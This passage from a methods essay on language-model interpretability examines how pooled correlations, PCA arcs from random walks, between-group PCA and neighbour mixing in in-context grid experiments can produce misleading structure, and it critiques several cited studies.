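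Splitting the data by task removed the negative correlation between similarity and transfer. Only the antonym vectors worked, reaching 57% accuracy with their own template on the base model, compared with 0% for capitalisation and 2% for sentiment. The capitalisation and sentiment vectors were more similar across templates than the antonym vectors, but they barely transferred, while the antonym vectors transferred moderately. Pooling the tasks therefore produced a negative correlation. Within tasks, the base model's correlations were −0.152 for antonyms, −0.099 for capitalisation and +0.253 for sentiment. Among the 48 combinations of task and layer, Nadaf found one significant negative correlation and nine significant positive ones.

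Nadaf suggests that the failing vectors resembled one another because they mostly captured the wording and format of the prompts, which varied less between templates than the task signal did. This is plausible, but the correlations alone can't confirm it.

### Twelve tasks instead of three

The larger study covered 12 tasks and six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each task had its own eight templates, which gave 672 ordered template pairs per model and 4,032 in total. The pooled correlation now ranged from −0.199 to +0.126. The task alone explained 40–59% of the variance in transfer accuracy, and similarity added at most 1.1 percentage points.

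A vector's accuracy on its own template predicted transfer much better, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.93. But those correlations also pool the tasks. Some of their strength probably comes from easy tasks, where accuracy is high with every template, so they may overstate how well own-template accuracy ranks templates within one task.

Nadaf calls the original negative correlation a small-sample artefact. The small number of tasks is a likely cause, but the larger study also used new templates, and accuracy on capitalisation, one of the two tasks that had pulled the pooled line down, rose from 0% to 41% on the same base Llama model. Computing the correlation for the original three tasks with the new vectors would show how much of the change came from adding tasks.

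### The reversal that remained

In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the pooled correlation was still negative, at −0.187, while the within-task correlations averaged +0.139. Nine of the 12 tasks had a positive correlation. The largest was +0.589, for naming the colour of an object. Without that task, the average was about +0.10.

Nadaf attributes the negative pooled correlation to a mix of easy tasks, which cluster at high similarity and high transfer, and hard tasks, which have varied similarity and low transfer. But that mix would normally produce a positive correlation. Suppose three easy tasks all have a similarity of 0.9 and a transfer accuracy of 0.9, and three hard tasks have similarities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 and a transfer accuracy of 0.1. The correlation across these six tasks is +0.65. For it to be negative, the hard tasks would need a higher average similarity than the easy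 ones.

Nadaf's own regression supports the same conclusion. With task identity included, the slope on similarity is positive in both Mistral models (+0.191 for the base version and +0.118 for the instruction-tuned one), which means the within-task covariance is positive. The total covariance is negative, so the between-task covariance must be negative. Tasks with better transfer therefore tended to have less similar vectors, as in the preliminary study. Nadaf is right that the mix of tasks causes the reversal, but Nadaf's description of that mix doesn't fit the numbers.

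Spelling a word backwards may be a hard task with very similar vectors. Mistral's accuracy on it was below 10%. Averaged across the six models, PC1 explained 80% of the variance among the task's eight template vectors, the highest share of any task. Nadaf interprets a high share as a sign that the vectors point in a common direction, but that is correct only if the PCA is uncentred. After centring, a high share means only that the differences between the vectors lie along one line.

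The preliminary study appears to have centred the vectors before PCA. The base model's vectors had an average similarity of 0.603. For eight vectors of equal length, uncentred PCA would then give PC1 an average share of at least 65%, but Nadaf reported shares of 30–51%. If the larger study used the same procedure, the 80% figure is little evidence about similarity. Plotting the 12 tasks' average similarity against their average transfer would show which tasks are responsible.

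The within-task correlations also pool 16 layers in the Mistral models. Similarity and steering accuracy can both change with depth, so pooling layers could cause a second reversal within a task. The preliminary study guards against this by splitting the data by both task and layer.

### Reversed, absent or accidental

A pooled correlation can mislead in three ways. In a true reversal, the relationship has the opposite sign within every group. The relationship can also vanish within groups, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Yule's association paradox. Its example is that people who sleep in their clothes tend to wake with a headache, but this correlation disappears among people who drank the same amount. Finally, a pooled correlation can result from which groups the researcher happened to include.

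In *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008) stress that in all such cases, adjusting for a third variable reverses, weakens or strengthens an association. The arithmetic is the same, but a reversal is evidence for the opposite relationship within groups, whereas an association that vanishes is evidence for no relationship.

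Nadaf's two studies contain four clearly negative pooled correlations:

| Model and number of tasks | Pooled correlation | Mean within-task correlation | Tasks with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, 3 tasks | −0.572 | 0.00 | 1 of 3 |
| Llama instruct, 3 tasks | −0.361 | +0.11 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral base, 12 tasks | −0.199 | −0.01 | 7 of 12 |
| Mistral instruct, 12 tasks | −0.187 | +0.14 | 9 of 12 |

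Only the instruction-tuned Llama meets the strict definition of a reversal, and it barely does, because one of its three correlations is +0.010. Nadaf also described the base Llama result as a reversal, but there the relationship mostly vanishes. The instruction-tuned Mistral shows a reversal on average, with three tasks as exceptions. The base Mistral result is ambiguous. Its mean within-task correlation is close to zero, but its regression slope is positive because the regression gives more weight to tasks in which similarity and transfer vary a lot. Its correlations also differ widely between tasks, from −0.461 to +0.282.

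Any of these patterns may also be accidental, because the slope between groups is estimated from only one average per group. If similarity and transfer were unrelated across tasks and roughly normally distributed, the averages of three randomly chosen tasks would have a correlation beyond ±0.9 about 29% of the time. With 12 tasks, that would happen less than once in 10,000 draws. The preliminary study's p-value, below 10⁻²³³, does not address this, because its calculation assumes that 2,688 pairs from three tasks are independent observations. The Mistral reversal also describes only these 12 tasks, and another 12 could give a different pooled sign.

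An effect that runs in opposite directions in different groups is a separate problem from a reversal caused by pooling. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three language models to reduce gender bias and tested them on questions about nine attributes, including age, religion and physical appearance. Accuracy improved on most attributes overall, but on questions that gave too little information for a definite answer, all three models became significantly worse on physical appearance. This is not Simpson's paradox, because the models answered the same questions before and after training. The mix of question types stayed fixed, so any overall gain had to come from a gain on at least one type.

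## What shapes appear in projections of data that lack them?

PCA can produce a smooth curve from random data when the inputs form a sequence and each vector is the previous one plus a random change. The simplest case is a random walk, in which every step is independent. A random walk in two dimensions looks like a scribble, but the PCA plot of one in thousands of dimensions is an arc that moves steadily along PC1 while going out and back along PC2. A reader could easily mistake this for two processes, one that develops throughout and one that peaks halfway.

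### Why a random walk becomes an arc

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived the shape. Each position x_t is the sum of the first t steps:

x_t = ξ_1 + ξ_2 + … + ξ_t.

Let the n positions be the rows of a table X and the steps be the rows of a table R. Each position is the sum of the steps up to and including it, so X = LR, where L is the summation matrix, with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it. The coordinates on a PCA plot come from the eigenvectors of the centred version of XXᵀ, the table of dot products between positions. Before centring, XXᵀ = L(RRᵀ)Lᵀ.

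In a space with many more dimensions than steps, independent steps are almost perpendicular. If their average squared length is 1, RRᵀ is close to the identity matrix, so XXᵀ is close to LLᵀ, which is not random. The entry of LLᵀ for times s and t is the smaller of s and t, which is the number of steps the two positions share. The squared distance between two positions is therefore about |s − t|, so all such walks have nearly the same shape and only their orientation is random.

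The inverse of LLᵀ undoes the summing. Away from the ends of the walk, it replaces each entry of a vector with twice that entry minus its two neighbours. Applied to a cosine, this gives

2cos(ωt) − cos(ω(t − 1)) − cos(ω(t + 1)) = 2(1 − cos ω) cos(ωt),

which is the same cosine, rescaled. Cosines are therefore eigenvectors. The ends of the walk and the centring restrict ω to about πk/n for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the matching eigenvalue of the centred LLᵀ is about n²/(π²k²). The total variance on the same scale is about n²/6, so component k explains a share of 6/(π²k²).

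| Component | Coordinate at step t follows | Explained variance | Shape when plotted against PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | cos(πt/n) | 61% | – |
| PC2 | cos(2πt/n) | 15% | Parabola |
| PC3 | cos(3πt/n) | 7% | S-shaped curve |
| PC4 | cos(4πt/n) | 4% | W-shaped curve |

The parabola follows from the identity cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. All these shapes are Lissajous curves, which a point traces when its two coordinates oscillate at different frequencies. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps of a random walk in 10,000 dimensions, and the projections matched these curves very closely. The distribution of the steps hardly matters as long as their variance is spread over many more directions than there are steps. With only a few dimensions, the plotted path stays ragged.

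The walk's steps have no preferred direction, even though PC1 explains 61% of the variance, which would normally suggest that the data have one dominant direction. PC1 would still be highly significant in a permutation test that scrambles each coordinate separately, because scrambling removes the dependence of each position on earlier ones along with any real structure.

Adding a constant drift to the random walk raises PC1's share of the variance but doesn't remove the arc, because coordinates on different components are always uncorrelated across the plotted points. If PC1 rises steadily with time, PC2 can't do the same, and the smoothest alternative is for it to rise and then fall, or the reverse.

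The arc disappears when a walk's position depends mostly on its recent steps. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied a walk in which every step removes a fraction α of the distance to a central point. Such a walk starts to differ from a free one after roughly 1/(α(2 − α)) steps. At α = 0.0001 that is about 5,000 steps, so a 1,000-step path still looks like a free random walk. At α = 0.1 it is about five steps, and the Lissajous curves are unrecognisable.

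### Layers, tokens and checkpoints

The residual stream is a running sum of updates, so an activation followed through the layers has the same form as x_t. If the updates pointed in unrelated directions, the projected path would be an arc that turns in the middle layers. A curve that peaks there is therefore weak evidence that the middle layers do something special. Real updates may well be related to one another, but the arc alone does not show that they are.

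Researchers also follow activations along the tokens of a text. Ning and colleagues averaged GPT-2's activations over texts and layers, which left one vector per token position. They plotted all 15 pairs of the first six components, and every pair showed a clear curve. In LLaMA, the early pairs showed a tail of initial positions leading into a dense cloud, and the later pairs showed only a cloud. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token, so its curve reflects something real about the model. Ning and colleagues conclude that the pattern is high-dimensional, which is right, but only token position varies along it, so the six wavy components are not evidence of six positional features.

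Training checkpoints are the third case. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded the parameters of ResNet-50, an image classifier, during 150,000 steps of training. They first used a random projection to reduce its about 25 million parameters to 30,000 dimensions. Over 1,500 steps in the middle of training, the PCA paths looked almost identical to those of a random walk, apart from extra variance on PC1. Yet the network was learning, and reached 71% accuracy, so a plot that resembles a random walk doesn't prove that the process is random.

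### One trajectory or many

A thousand checkpoints from one training run all lie on a single path, so they provide little evidence about which features of that path would recur in another run. Pooling paths from several independent runs helps to separate recurring features from those specific to one run.

When m independent random walks start from the same point in a very high-dimensional space, their steps are all perpendicular to one another, so no direction can capture much of every walk. Extending the derivation above to m walks shows that the first m − 1 components tie, each with a share of (4/π²)/(m/2 − 1/3) of the variance. For two walks this is still 61%, as for one walk, because two walks from the same starting point form a single longer walk. The share falls to 19% for five walks, 9% for ten and 4% for twenty.

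The arc disappears from the top components too. Each walk becomes a nearly straight spoke from the common start, so the plot looks like a star. The angles between the spokes are arbitrary because the top components explain equal variance. An arc shared by many independent paths is therefore much better evidence than an arc from a single path.

Running more prompts through the same model doesn't provide independent paths, because every prompt passes through the same weights. Any part of a layer's update that all prompts share contributes to one average path. Pooling a thousand prompts shows that path more clearly, but it is still a single path with as many steps as the model has updates.

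Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) pooled 24 training runs of small transformers in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Each transformer saw input-output pairs generated by a hidden linear rule and had to predict the next output. The runs differed in how many rules the training data contained. A model can memorise those rules, or it can learn ridge regression, a general method that also works on new rules. To compare the runs, Carroll and colleagues represented each checkpoint by its predictions on the same 512 sequences.

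The first two components explained 27.5% of the variance. The figure would be about 7% for 24 independent random walks and 76% for a single walk, so the runs appear to share part of their path. The comparison is rough because the checkpoints were unevenly spaced and the runs all began from the same parameters. For intermediate numbers of rules, the paths bent towards ridge regression, then turned away towards memorisation.

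Carroll and colleagues warn that random walks also produce such turning points. They trust theirs because each path turns at about the time when the model's error on new rules, an independent measurement, is lowest. That time varied from step 2,570 with 16 rules to step 14,700 with 128, and there is no reason to expect an artefact of the projection to follow the error from run to run.

The curves also depended on which checkpoints went into the PCA. Logarithmically spaced checkpoints, which are dense early in training, gave curves similar to those from the full set, while evenly spaced ones gave fairly different curves. The choice of checkpoints changes the mix of early and late training, just as the choice of statements changes the mix of topics.

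### Phantom oscillations and horseshoes

PCA produces sinusoidal components from random walks, and more generally whenever points lie along a continuum, such as time, space or rank, and nearby points resemble each other. Shinn (2023) named these components "phantom oscillations" because the data don't oscillate. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, compare PCA on smooth signals to a filter that keeps low frequencies. Many different signals look alike after such a filter, so similar components can come from very different datasets.

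Small misalignments have the same effect. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through a case in which neurons recorded in different sessions all follow one bell-shaped signal z(t), but neuron i has strength a_i and a small time shift τ_i. Its response is then

a_i z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t).

The second term adds a component shaped like the signal's slope, which rises and then dips. PCA therefore finds at least two components even though there is only one signal. Coordinates of an activation that peak at slightly different token positions would also produce extra components.

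Statisticians have known the arc for decades as the horseshoe effect. It appeared when archaeologists tried to order finds and when ecologists compared sites along a gradient. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) examines it in the votes of 401 members of the 2005 US House of Representatives on 669 roll calls. The analysis mainly uses multidimensional scaling, which places points so that the distances between them match a table of dissimilarities. The plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party, and PCA on the votes gave a similar picture.

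Their model explains the curves with a single left–right line. Each bill has a cut point on the line, and members on one side of it vote the opposite way from members on the other. Moving along the line flips one vote after another, and no vote flips back. The squared distance between two voting records is therefore proportional to the distance along the line, as it is to elapsed time in a random walk, and PCA gives the same cosines. PC2 puts moderates at one end and both extremes at the other, which looks like a second political dimension although the model has only one.

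### When the curve carries information

The ordering in the House votes was real, and only the extra dimension was spurious. The same is often true in language models. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain why months form a circle in models' activations and historical years form a rippled curve. How often two months appear together in text depends mainly on the time between them. They prove that a word-embedding model, which learns one vector per word from these co-occurrences, must then have sinusoidal components. The predicted curves also matched the internal representations of a large language model.

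When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months occur together, the circle of months remained in embeddings of moderate dimension. They attribute this to the many other words that still carry information about the time of year because their use varies with the season.

A closed circle is better evidence of structure than an open arc. For the months to form a circle, December must resemble January, and smoothness along a line doesn't produce that resemblance. Explained variance is less useful for distinguishing real structure from a random walk. In Karkada and colleagues' model for cyclic concepts, wave n has variance proportional to 1/(1 + σ²π²n²), where σ measures how far the similarity between words extends. When σ is large, the variance falls off as 1/n², as in a random walk.

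*On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) applies the same argument to a model's representations of numbers. For numbers below about 800, the similarity between two representations is approximately a function of the difference between the two numbers, which would produce the waves. The paper doesn't prove that training has to create this symmetry.

In training runs, an arc can also show when a model changed. Suppose a model hardly changes until step 10,000, moves quickly until step 20,000 and then settles. PC1 will mostly separate the early state from the late one, so it tracks the model's development, changing quickly between those steps and very little outside them. Carroll and colleagues likewise interpret their PC1 as development time. PC2 will peak near step 15,000, even if the run lasts 150,000 steps. This peak would appear even if the model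 moved at random during the change, so it locates the middle of the change without showing that anything distinctive happened there.

In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The learned vectors for these numbers formed a helix in the first three components. The researchers give two reasons to think the components are meaningful rather than phantoms. Keeping only a few components preserved most of the network's accuracy. The patterns also differed from phantom oscillations, in which each component has its own frequency and slower waves explain more variance.

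The accuracy result is fairly weak evidence against a phantom, because a few slow waves are enough to preserve the order of the numbers, and binding energy depends strongly on that order. The patterns are more convincing, because the top two components for protons separate even numbers from odd ones. An even–odd pattern reverses at every step, so it is the fastest possible wave. In a random walk with 118 positions, one for each proton number, it would have less than 1/5,000 of PC1's variance, so smoothness can't explain why it appears among the top components.

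Kitouni and colleagues also fitted a helix to the vectors and changed its shape to see how the predictions responded. Lengthening it shifted the predicted energies by a constant, much like one term of the standard formula for binding energy. This is stronger evidence than the plot because it shows that the network's output depends on the geometry.

### t-SNE and UMAP

Researchers often turn to t-SNE and UMAP when PCA shows too little. Both methods try to keep neighbouring inputs close together rather than find directions of high variance. UMAP links each input to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, often 15, then arranges the points on a plane by pulling linked points together and pushing others apart. t-SNE gives nearby points a high probability of being neighbours, then searches for a layout with similar probabilities. Its main setting, perplexity, is roughly the number of neighbours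 considered for each point.

An input's neighbours depend on which other inputs are in the pool. If a stratum has only 10 inputs and UMAP uses 15 neighbours, each input must link to at least six inputs from other strata, which pulls the stratum towards them. With 100 inputs, the same stratum could form a separate cluster. Doubling the size of every stratum leaves PCA almost unchanged, but the 15 nearest neighbours then cover a smaller region, so UMAP can split a continuous cloud into pieces.

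Cluster sizes are unreliable because both methods adjust their distance scale to the local density, so a tight cluster and a loose one can occupy similar areas. The gaps between clusters are unreliable because hardly any links connect well-separated clusters, so the distance between them depends largely on repulsion and the starting layout.

Ning and colleagues fitted UMAP to 100,000 of 5.8 million vectors and plotted another 500,000. The outputs of attention layers and MLPs occupied separate regions in every run, and PCA showed the same separation. But some LLaMA plots contained outliers that squeezed all other points into a small area. When they fitted UMAP to 500,000 vectors instead, extreme outliers appeared almost every time, and a full day of adjusting the settings didn't eliminate them.

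Two of these outliers came from different texts, one at a full stop and one at a vertical bar. They nearly overlapped on the plot, so someone who saw only the plot would have taken them for near-identical activations, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.08.

Biologists use t-SNE and UMAP to map cell types, and have argued about both methods at length. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter argued in 2023 that the plots distort distances so badly that forcing the data into the outline of an elephant does about as well. Jan Lause, Philipp Berens and Dmitry Kobak replied in 2024 that this comparison used the wrong measures. They agreed that the methods don't preserve distances, but found that both keep neighbours and known cell types together far better than the elephant does. For activations, this supports using the plots to find candidate groups and then testing them in the original space, where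 the distances are intact.

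## Does averaging activations before the projection create structure?

Researchers often average activations before running PCA because individual inputs differ in many ways that are irrelevant to the question being studied. The average of n activations keeps whatever the n inputs have in common and, if the inputs are independent, divides the variance of everything else by n. The resulting projection can still mislead, because the leftover variation can form clusters and the inputs may share something other than the concept the researcher had in mind.

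### Averaging over games

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* averages activations over games so that differences between games don't hide the round-by-round pattern. In each game, a player presses four buttons over several rounds and then names the one biased towards red. The researchers recorded gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, playing 50 games at each of two levels of reasoning effort.

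The researchers averaged the activations from all games in which the model had chosen the same button in the same round. Sixteen rounds and four buttons give 64 averages for each layer and effort level, each covering about 12 activations. They then fitted PCA to the 64 averages at layer 1 and projected one game onto the components. In that game, the evidence favoured button C at first and button A from about round 11. At high effort, the game's path moved from the centre of the averages for C to the centre of those for A. At low effort, it stayed near the centre for C. Both paths matched the predictions of a model fitted to the choices alone.

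This procedure fits the axes to group averages and then plots individual points on those axes. Biologists have used it for decades, and it can make groups that don't differ look separate.

### Three groups from one distribution

In morphometrics, the statistical study of biological shape, the procedure is called between-group PCA. Bookstein (2019), in *Pathologies of Between-Groups Principal Components Analysis in Geometric Morphometrics*, applied it to 30 simulated specimens, each with 300 independent measurements drawn from the same normal distribution. Bookstein arbitrarily divided the specimens into three groups of ten, so the groups differed only by chance. On the plot, they still formed three cleanly separated clusters at the corners of a nearly equilateral triangle.

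The clusters appear because every specimen contributes to its own group's average. Suppose there are p independent measurements with mean 0 and variance 1, and n specimens in each group. A group's average, m, has variance 1/n in each dimension, so its length is about √(p/n). The dot product of specimen x_i with the average of its own group is

x_i · m = |x_i|²/n + (1/n) Σ x_i · x_j, summed over the other specimens j in the group.

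The first term is about p/n, because |x_i|² is about p. The second is zero on average, because the specimens are independent. Dividing by the length of m gives the specimen's coordinate along the direction of its group's average:

(p/n) / √(p/n) = √(p/n).

Specimens from the other groups have an average coordinate of zero in this direction, and the standard deviation within each group is about 1. With 300 measurements and ten specimens per group, each group's average lies √30 ≈ 5.5 within-group standard deviations from zero along a direction of its own. The three directions are nearly perpendicular, so every pair of group averages is about √60 ≈ 7.7 apart, which produces the triangle. PCA then projects the specimens onto the plane through the three averages, which contains all of the distance between the groups but only two of the 300 dimensions in which specimens vary within a group.

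The triangle passes some common checks. Bookstein refitted the axes 30 times, leaving out a different specimen each time, and always got the same triangle. There are about 925 billion ways to divide 30 specimens into three groups of ten, and each random division that Bookstein tried gave the same triangle on an unrelated plane. If randomly shuffled groups separate as well as the real ones, the separation is not evidence that the real groups differ.

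Projecting held-out specimens also exposes the problem. Because they were not used to compute the averages, their expected coordinates are zero in all three directions, and specimens from all three groups land in one cloud in the middle of the triangle.

The effect is stronger for small groups because their averages are noisier. With 300 measurements, noise moves the average of a group of five by 7.7 standard deviations and that of a group of 20 by 3.9, so the smallest groups tend to fall at the ends of the axes. Bookstein points out that this is a serious problem in studies of human evolution, where some groups contain only a few fossils.

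Bookstein recommended between-group PCA in a 2011 paper with a co-author and withdrew the advice in 2019. One plot in the 2011 paper compared bonobos with two chimpanzee subspecies on 86 variables and showed the two subspecies partly separated. A simulation in which the two subspecies had the same true average produced much the same plot.

### Correlated dimensions

Language models have thousands of dimensions, so the formula seems to predict enormous shifts. But the dimensions of real activations are correlated, which makes the effect smaller. If the within-group covariance has eigenvalues λ_k, the same derivation gives a shift of

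√(p_eff/n), where p_eff = (Σ λ_k)² / Σ λ_k².

The effective dimension p_eff equals p when all the eigenvalues are equal and falls towards 1 when one dominates. For Llama-3.1-8B without the first token position, PC1 explained 2.9% of the variance, as given earlier. No other component can explain more, so p_eff was at least 1/0.029 ≈ 34, and it cannot exceed the model's 4,096 dimensions. The shift would therefore be between 1.9 and 20 standard deviations with ten activations per group, and between 0.2 and 2 with 1,000. Groups of ten are unsafe even at the low end of this range, while groups of 1,000 may be fine.

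Each of the 64 averages in the button game covers only about 12 activations, but the averages can't consist only of independent noise. If they did, four of 63 components would explain less than 10% of the variance, whereas the top four explained 61% at high effort and 64% at low effort. Some of that concentration could come from the order of the rounds, since any smooth sequence concentrates its variance in a few components.

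The path of the single game is harder to interpret. The researchers coloured each round by the nearest of four centres, one per button, measured in the full 2,880-dimensional space. Each centre is the average of about 200 activations, and the paper doesn't mention leaving this game out when computing them. If it was included, each activation pulled its own button's centre towards itself. The nearest centre would then match the model's choice more often than the 25% expected by chance, even if activations carried no information about that choice. It would match about 99% of the time if activations varied independently in all 2,880 dimensions, and about 40% of the time if their effective dimension was 50.

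The activations carry information about the choice, because linear probes predicted it on held-out data with an R² above 0.8. But that information may be fairly superficial. The activations come from the last five tokens of the model's reasoning, and layer 1 is close to the input, so they may largely reflect the letter the model has just written. Recomputing the centres without the plotted game would show how much of that game's path depends on its own contribution to them.

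### A grid from a random walk

Larger groups shrink the between-group artefact but don't remove unwanted features that every input in a group shares. One such feature, the preceding word, is central to a dispute about how language models learn from context.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), placed 16 unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a 4×4 grid. They generated a random walk between horizontal and vertical neighbours on the grid, and gave Llama-3.1-8B only the resulting list of words. To measure whether the model had learned which words could follow each other, they added up the probability it gave to the current word's neighbours.

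For the plot, they took activations at layer 26 of 32 and averaged them separately for each word over the most recent 50 tokens, using a batch of 16 walks. They then ran PCA on the 16 word averages. After a short walk the points showed no particular order, but after a long one they formed a recognisable grid, with neighbouring words next to each other. When the words were arranged in a ring or a hexagonal lattice, the plots showed those shapes. When the words were the days of the week in a shuffled ring, the first two components showed the days in their usual order and the next two showed the shuffled ring.

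Park and colleagues measured the match between averages and graph with the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the averages of neighbouring words:

E = Σ A_ij |h_i − h_j|².

Here h_i is the average for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar averages. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues also proved that if the averages minimise the energy without collapsing to a point, a plot of their first two components must show the graph. They concluded that the model reorganises its representations to match the graph, and that this lets it predict valid steps.

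They considered a simpler explanation, that the model copies neighbours it has already seen, and rejected it because the predicted accuracy curve didn't fit. But their copying model becomes perfect as soon as a word has appeared once or twice. The poor fit rules out perfect copying, but it doesn't rule out a circuit that copies unreliably and improves with repetition.

### One round of mixing

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, proposed an induction circuit, which consists of two kinds of attention head, the units that move information between token positions. Previous-token heads copy information about each token to the position after it. Induction heads then find earlier occurrences of the current token and retrieve the tokens that followed them. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the circuit predicts "bird" when "apple" appears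 again. In a random walk, any token that followed the current one earlier is a valid next step, so the circuit can solve the task without a map.

The grid could be a side effect of the previous-token heads. At each position they add some information about the preceding word, which in a random walk is always a neighbour. The average for "apple" therefore contains "apple" plus a mixture of its neighbours. To test whether this is enough, Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector e_i in 4,096 dimensions, for which PCA showed no pattern. Arditi then added to each vector the average of its neighbours' vectors, once:

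ẽ_i = e_i + (1/|N(i)|) Σ e_j, summed over the words j in N(i), the neighbours of i.

PCA on the 16 new vectors showed a clear grid.

Random high-dimensional vectors are nearly perpendicular, so two mixed vectors are similar only to the extent that they contain the same words. In the middle of a large grid, where every word has four neighbours, the cosine similarity is 0.4 between adjacent words, 0.1 between diagonal ones, 0.05 between words two steps apart in a straight line and 0 beyond that. Because similarity falls with distance on the grid, PCA produces a map of the grid. On the 4×4 grid, the first two components explain about 37% of the variance in the mixed vectors, compared with 13% in the unmixed ones.

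The formula also explains why the grid in the original plots is wider in the middle than at the edges, which Park and colleagues attributed to the walk visiting central words more often. In Arditi's toy model every word counts once, yet the gap between the two middle columns is still about twice the gap between a middle column and an outer one. Differences in frequency therefore aren't needed to explain the shape, though they may contribute to it.

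When Arditi plotted the individual activations instead of the averages, each word's activations split into clusters according to the word before it. For example, activations for "math" after "plane" lay between the centres for "plane" and "math". Averaging hides these clusters, which are the best visible evidence of mixing.

Averaging alone doesn't create the grid. In the toy model, the mixing is already present in each activation, so PCA on unaveraged pairs of words would still separate left from right and top from bottom. The between-group artefact can't explain the grid either, since it places all groups at equal distances. After averaging, each point represents a word and its surroundings instead of a word that follows a particular other word, which makes it easy to read the points as places on a map.

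### What happens when the heads are switched off

Arditi also tested induction heads and previous-token heads in Llama-3.1-8B by setting their outputs to zero. Arditi ranked the model's 1,024 heads by how strongly they showed each behavior on repeated random text.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.90 | Yes |
| 32 random heads | About 0.85 | Not shown |
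| Top 4 induction heads | About 0.60 | Not shown |
| Top 32 induction heads | About 0.40 | Yes |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 | Not shown |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | About 0.30 | No |

The fourth row is the strongest evidence against the original interpretation, because accuracy fell by more than half while the grid remained. So a grid in the averages is not enough for the model to do the task. The last row supports the mixing explanation, since removing the heads that mix neighbours also removed the grid.

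The toy model doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many tokens, since previous-token heads work from the start of the text. Fuller averages can't account for the delay, because Park and colleagues' window covers the same number of tokens at every context length above 50. Something must accumulate as the walk goes on. Arditi acknowledges this gap, and also that real heads transform the information they copy instead of simply adding it, and that the network mixes information over many layers.

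### Does the model use the grid?

A side effect can still influence the model's output. Park and colleagues tested this by changing the first two components of the current word's activation to match those of another word. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change and 16% with a random one. Changing three components raised the figure to 68%. They describe the components as having some causal role but not as a full explanation.

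*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) replicated the grid and removed the subspace that contains it. Because that subspace varies a little between walks, Ransome combined the top two components from ten walks into a three-dimensional subspace. Deleting it lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting a random three-dimensional subspace left accuracy at 89.7%. Switching off the top 32 previous-token heads lowered accuracy to 28%, and deleting the subspace as well lowered it to 20%, close to the chance level of 18.8%. Ransome concludes that the geometry is part of how these heads contribute to the task.

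These experiments show that the directions matter, but not that the model uses them as a map. The 16 averages differ along these directions, so deleting them removes some of the information about which word is current. Any method of predicting the next word, including copying, needs that information. A random subspace is a weak control because three random directions out of 4,096 contain almost none of it. A better control would delete three directions that distinguish the words equally well but don't show the grid.

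Ransome's other measurements support the mixing explanation. Different walks gave similar subspaces when the words and their positions stayed the same, but changing the positions of the same words gave almost unrelated subspaces. Mixing would have this effect because moving a word gives it different neighbours.

If the model had learned a map, we might also expect it to use the map later. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori and colleagues (2026) found that models reliably continue a walk when it is at the start of their own response, but struggle when the walk is in the user's message and the next word comes in their reply, even with longer walks. Lepori and colleagues call the learned representations "largely inert". The result fits a copying circuit, which works best when the current word comes right before the prediction.

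### Two graphs at once

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) replied in *Belief or Circuitry?* that copying is only part of the explanation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B alternating segments of walks on a 4×4 grid and a 16-word ring, and varied the share of each. In one experiment, both graphs used the same 16 words. They report that with equal shares, PCA on the per-word average activations recovers both the grid and the ring, in orthogonal subspaces. They argue that a copying circuit would produce a single blend of the two.

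Orthogonality is weak evidence here, because principal components are always orthogonal. The paper's figure also draws the grid's edges and the ring's edges over the same two-dimensional plots, and the paper lists measuring the angles between the subspaces as a next step. Mixing with neighbours could also be enough on its own for PCA to find both graphs. Suppose each word's vector is mixed equally with its grid neighbours and its ring neighbours. If the order of the ring is unrelated to the layout of the grid, the pattern that draws the ring is nearly uncorrelated with the pattern that draws the grid. By a rough calculation, the mixing would then about double the variance of both patterns and leave the variance along the average direction almost unchanged.

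Kowalyshyn and colleagues did not run this neighbour-mixing baseline on mixed graphs. Doing so would take only a few lines of code, using the same words, layouts and shares as in the experiment. If the baseline reproduced their plots, the plots would not be evidence that the model infers two structures. If the baseline produced only a blurred map while the model's activations produced two clear ones, their argument would be much stronger.

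The paper's energy measure doesn't support the claim that structure grows with context. The measure is the Dirichlet energy divided by the overall spread of the averages, so lower values mean more graph structure. For the ring, it rose from 0.785 at a short context to 0.828 ± 0.076 at 1,400 tokens. This is a change toward less structure, and it is smaller than the stated uncertainty. Yet the paper presents it as evidence that the geometry develops together with the model's accuracy.

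On a 16-word ring, unrelated vectors would have a normalised energy of about 1.07, and one full round of neighbour mixing would lower it to 0.40. Adding the neighbours' average at about a quarter strength would give 0.83. The measured values therefore suggest some ring structure, but no more than weak mixing could produce.

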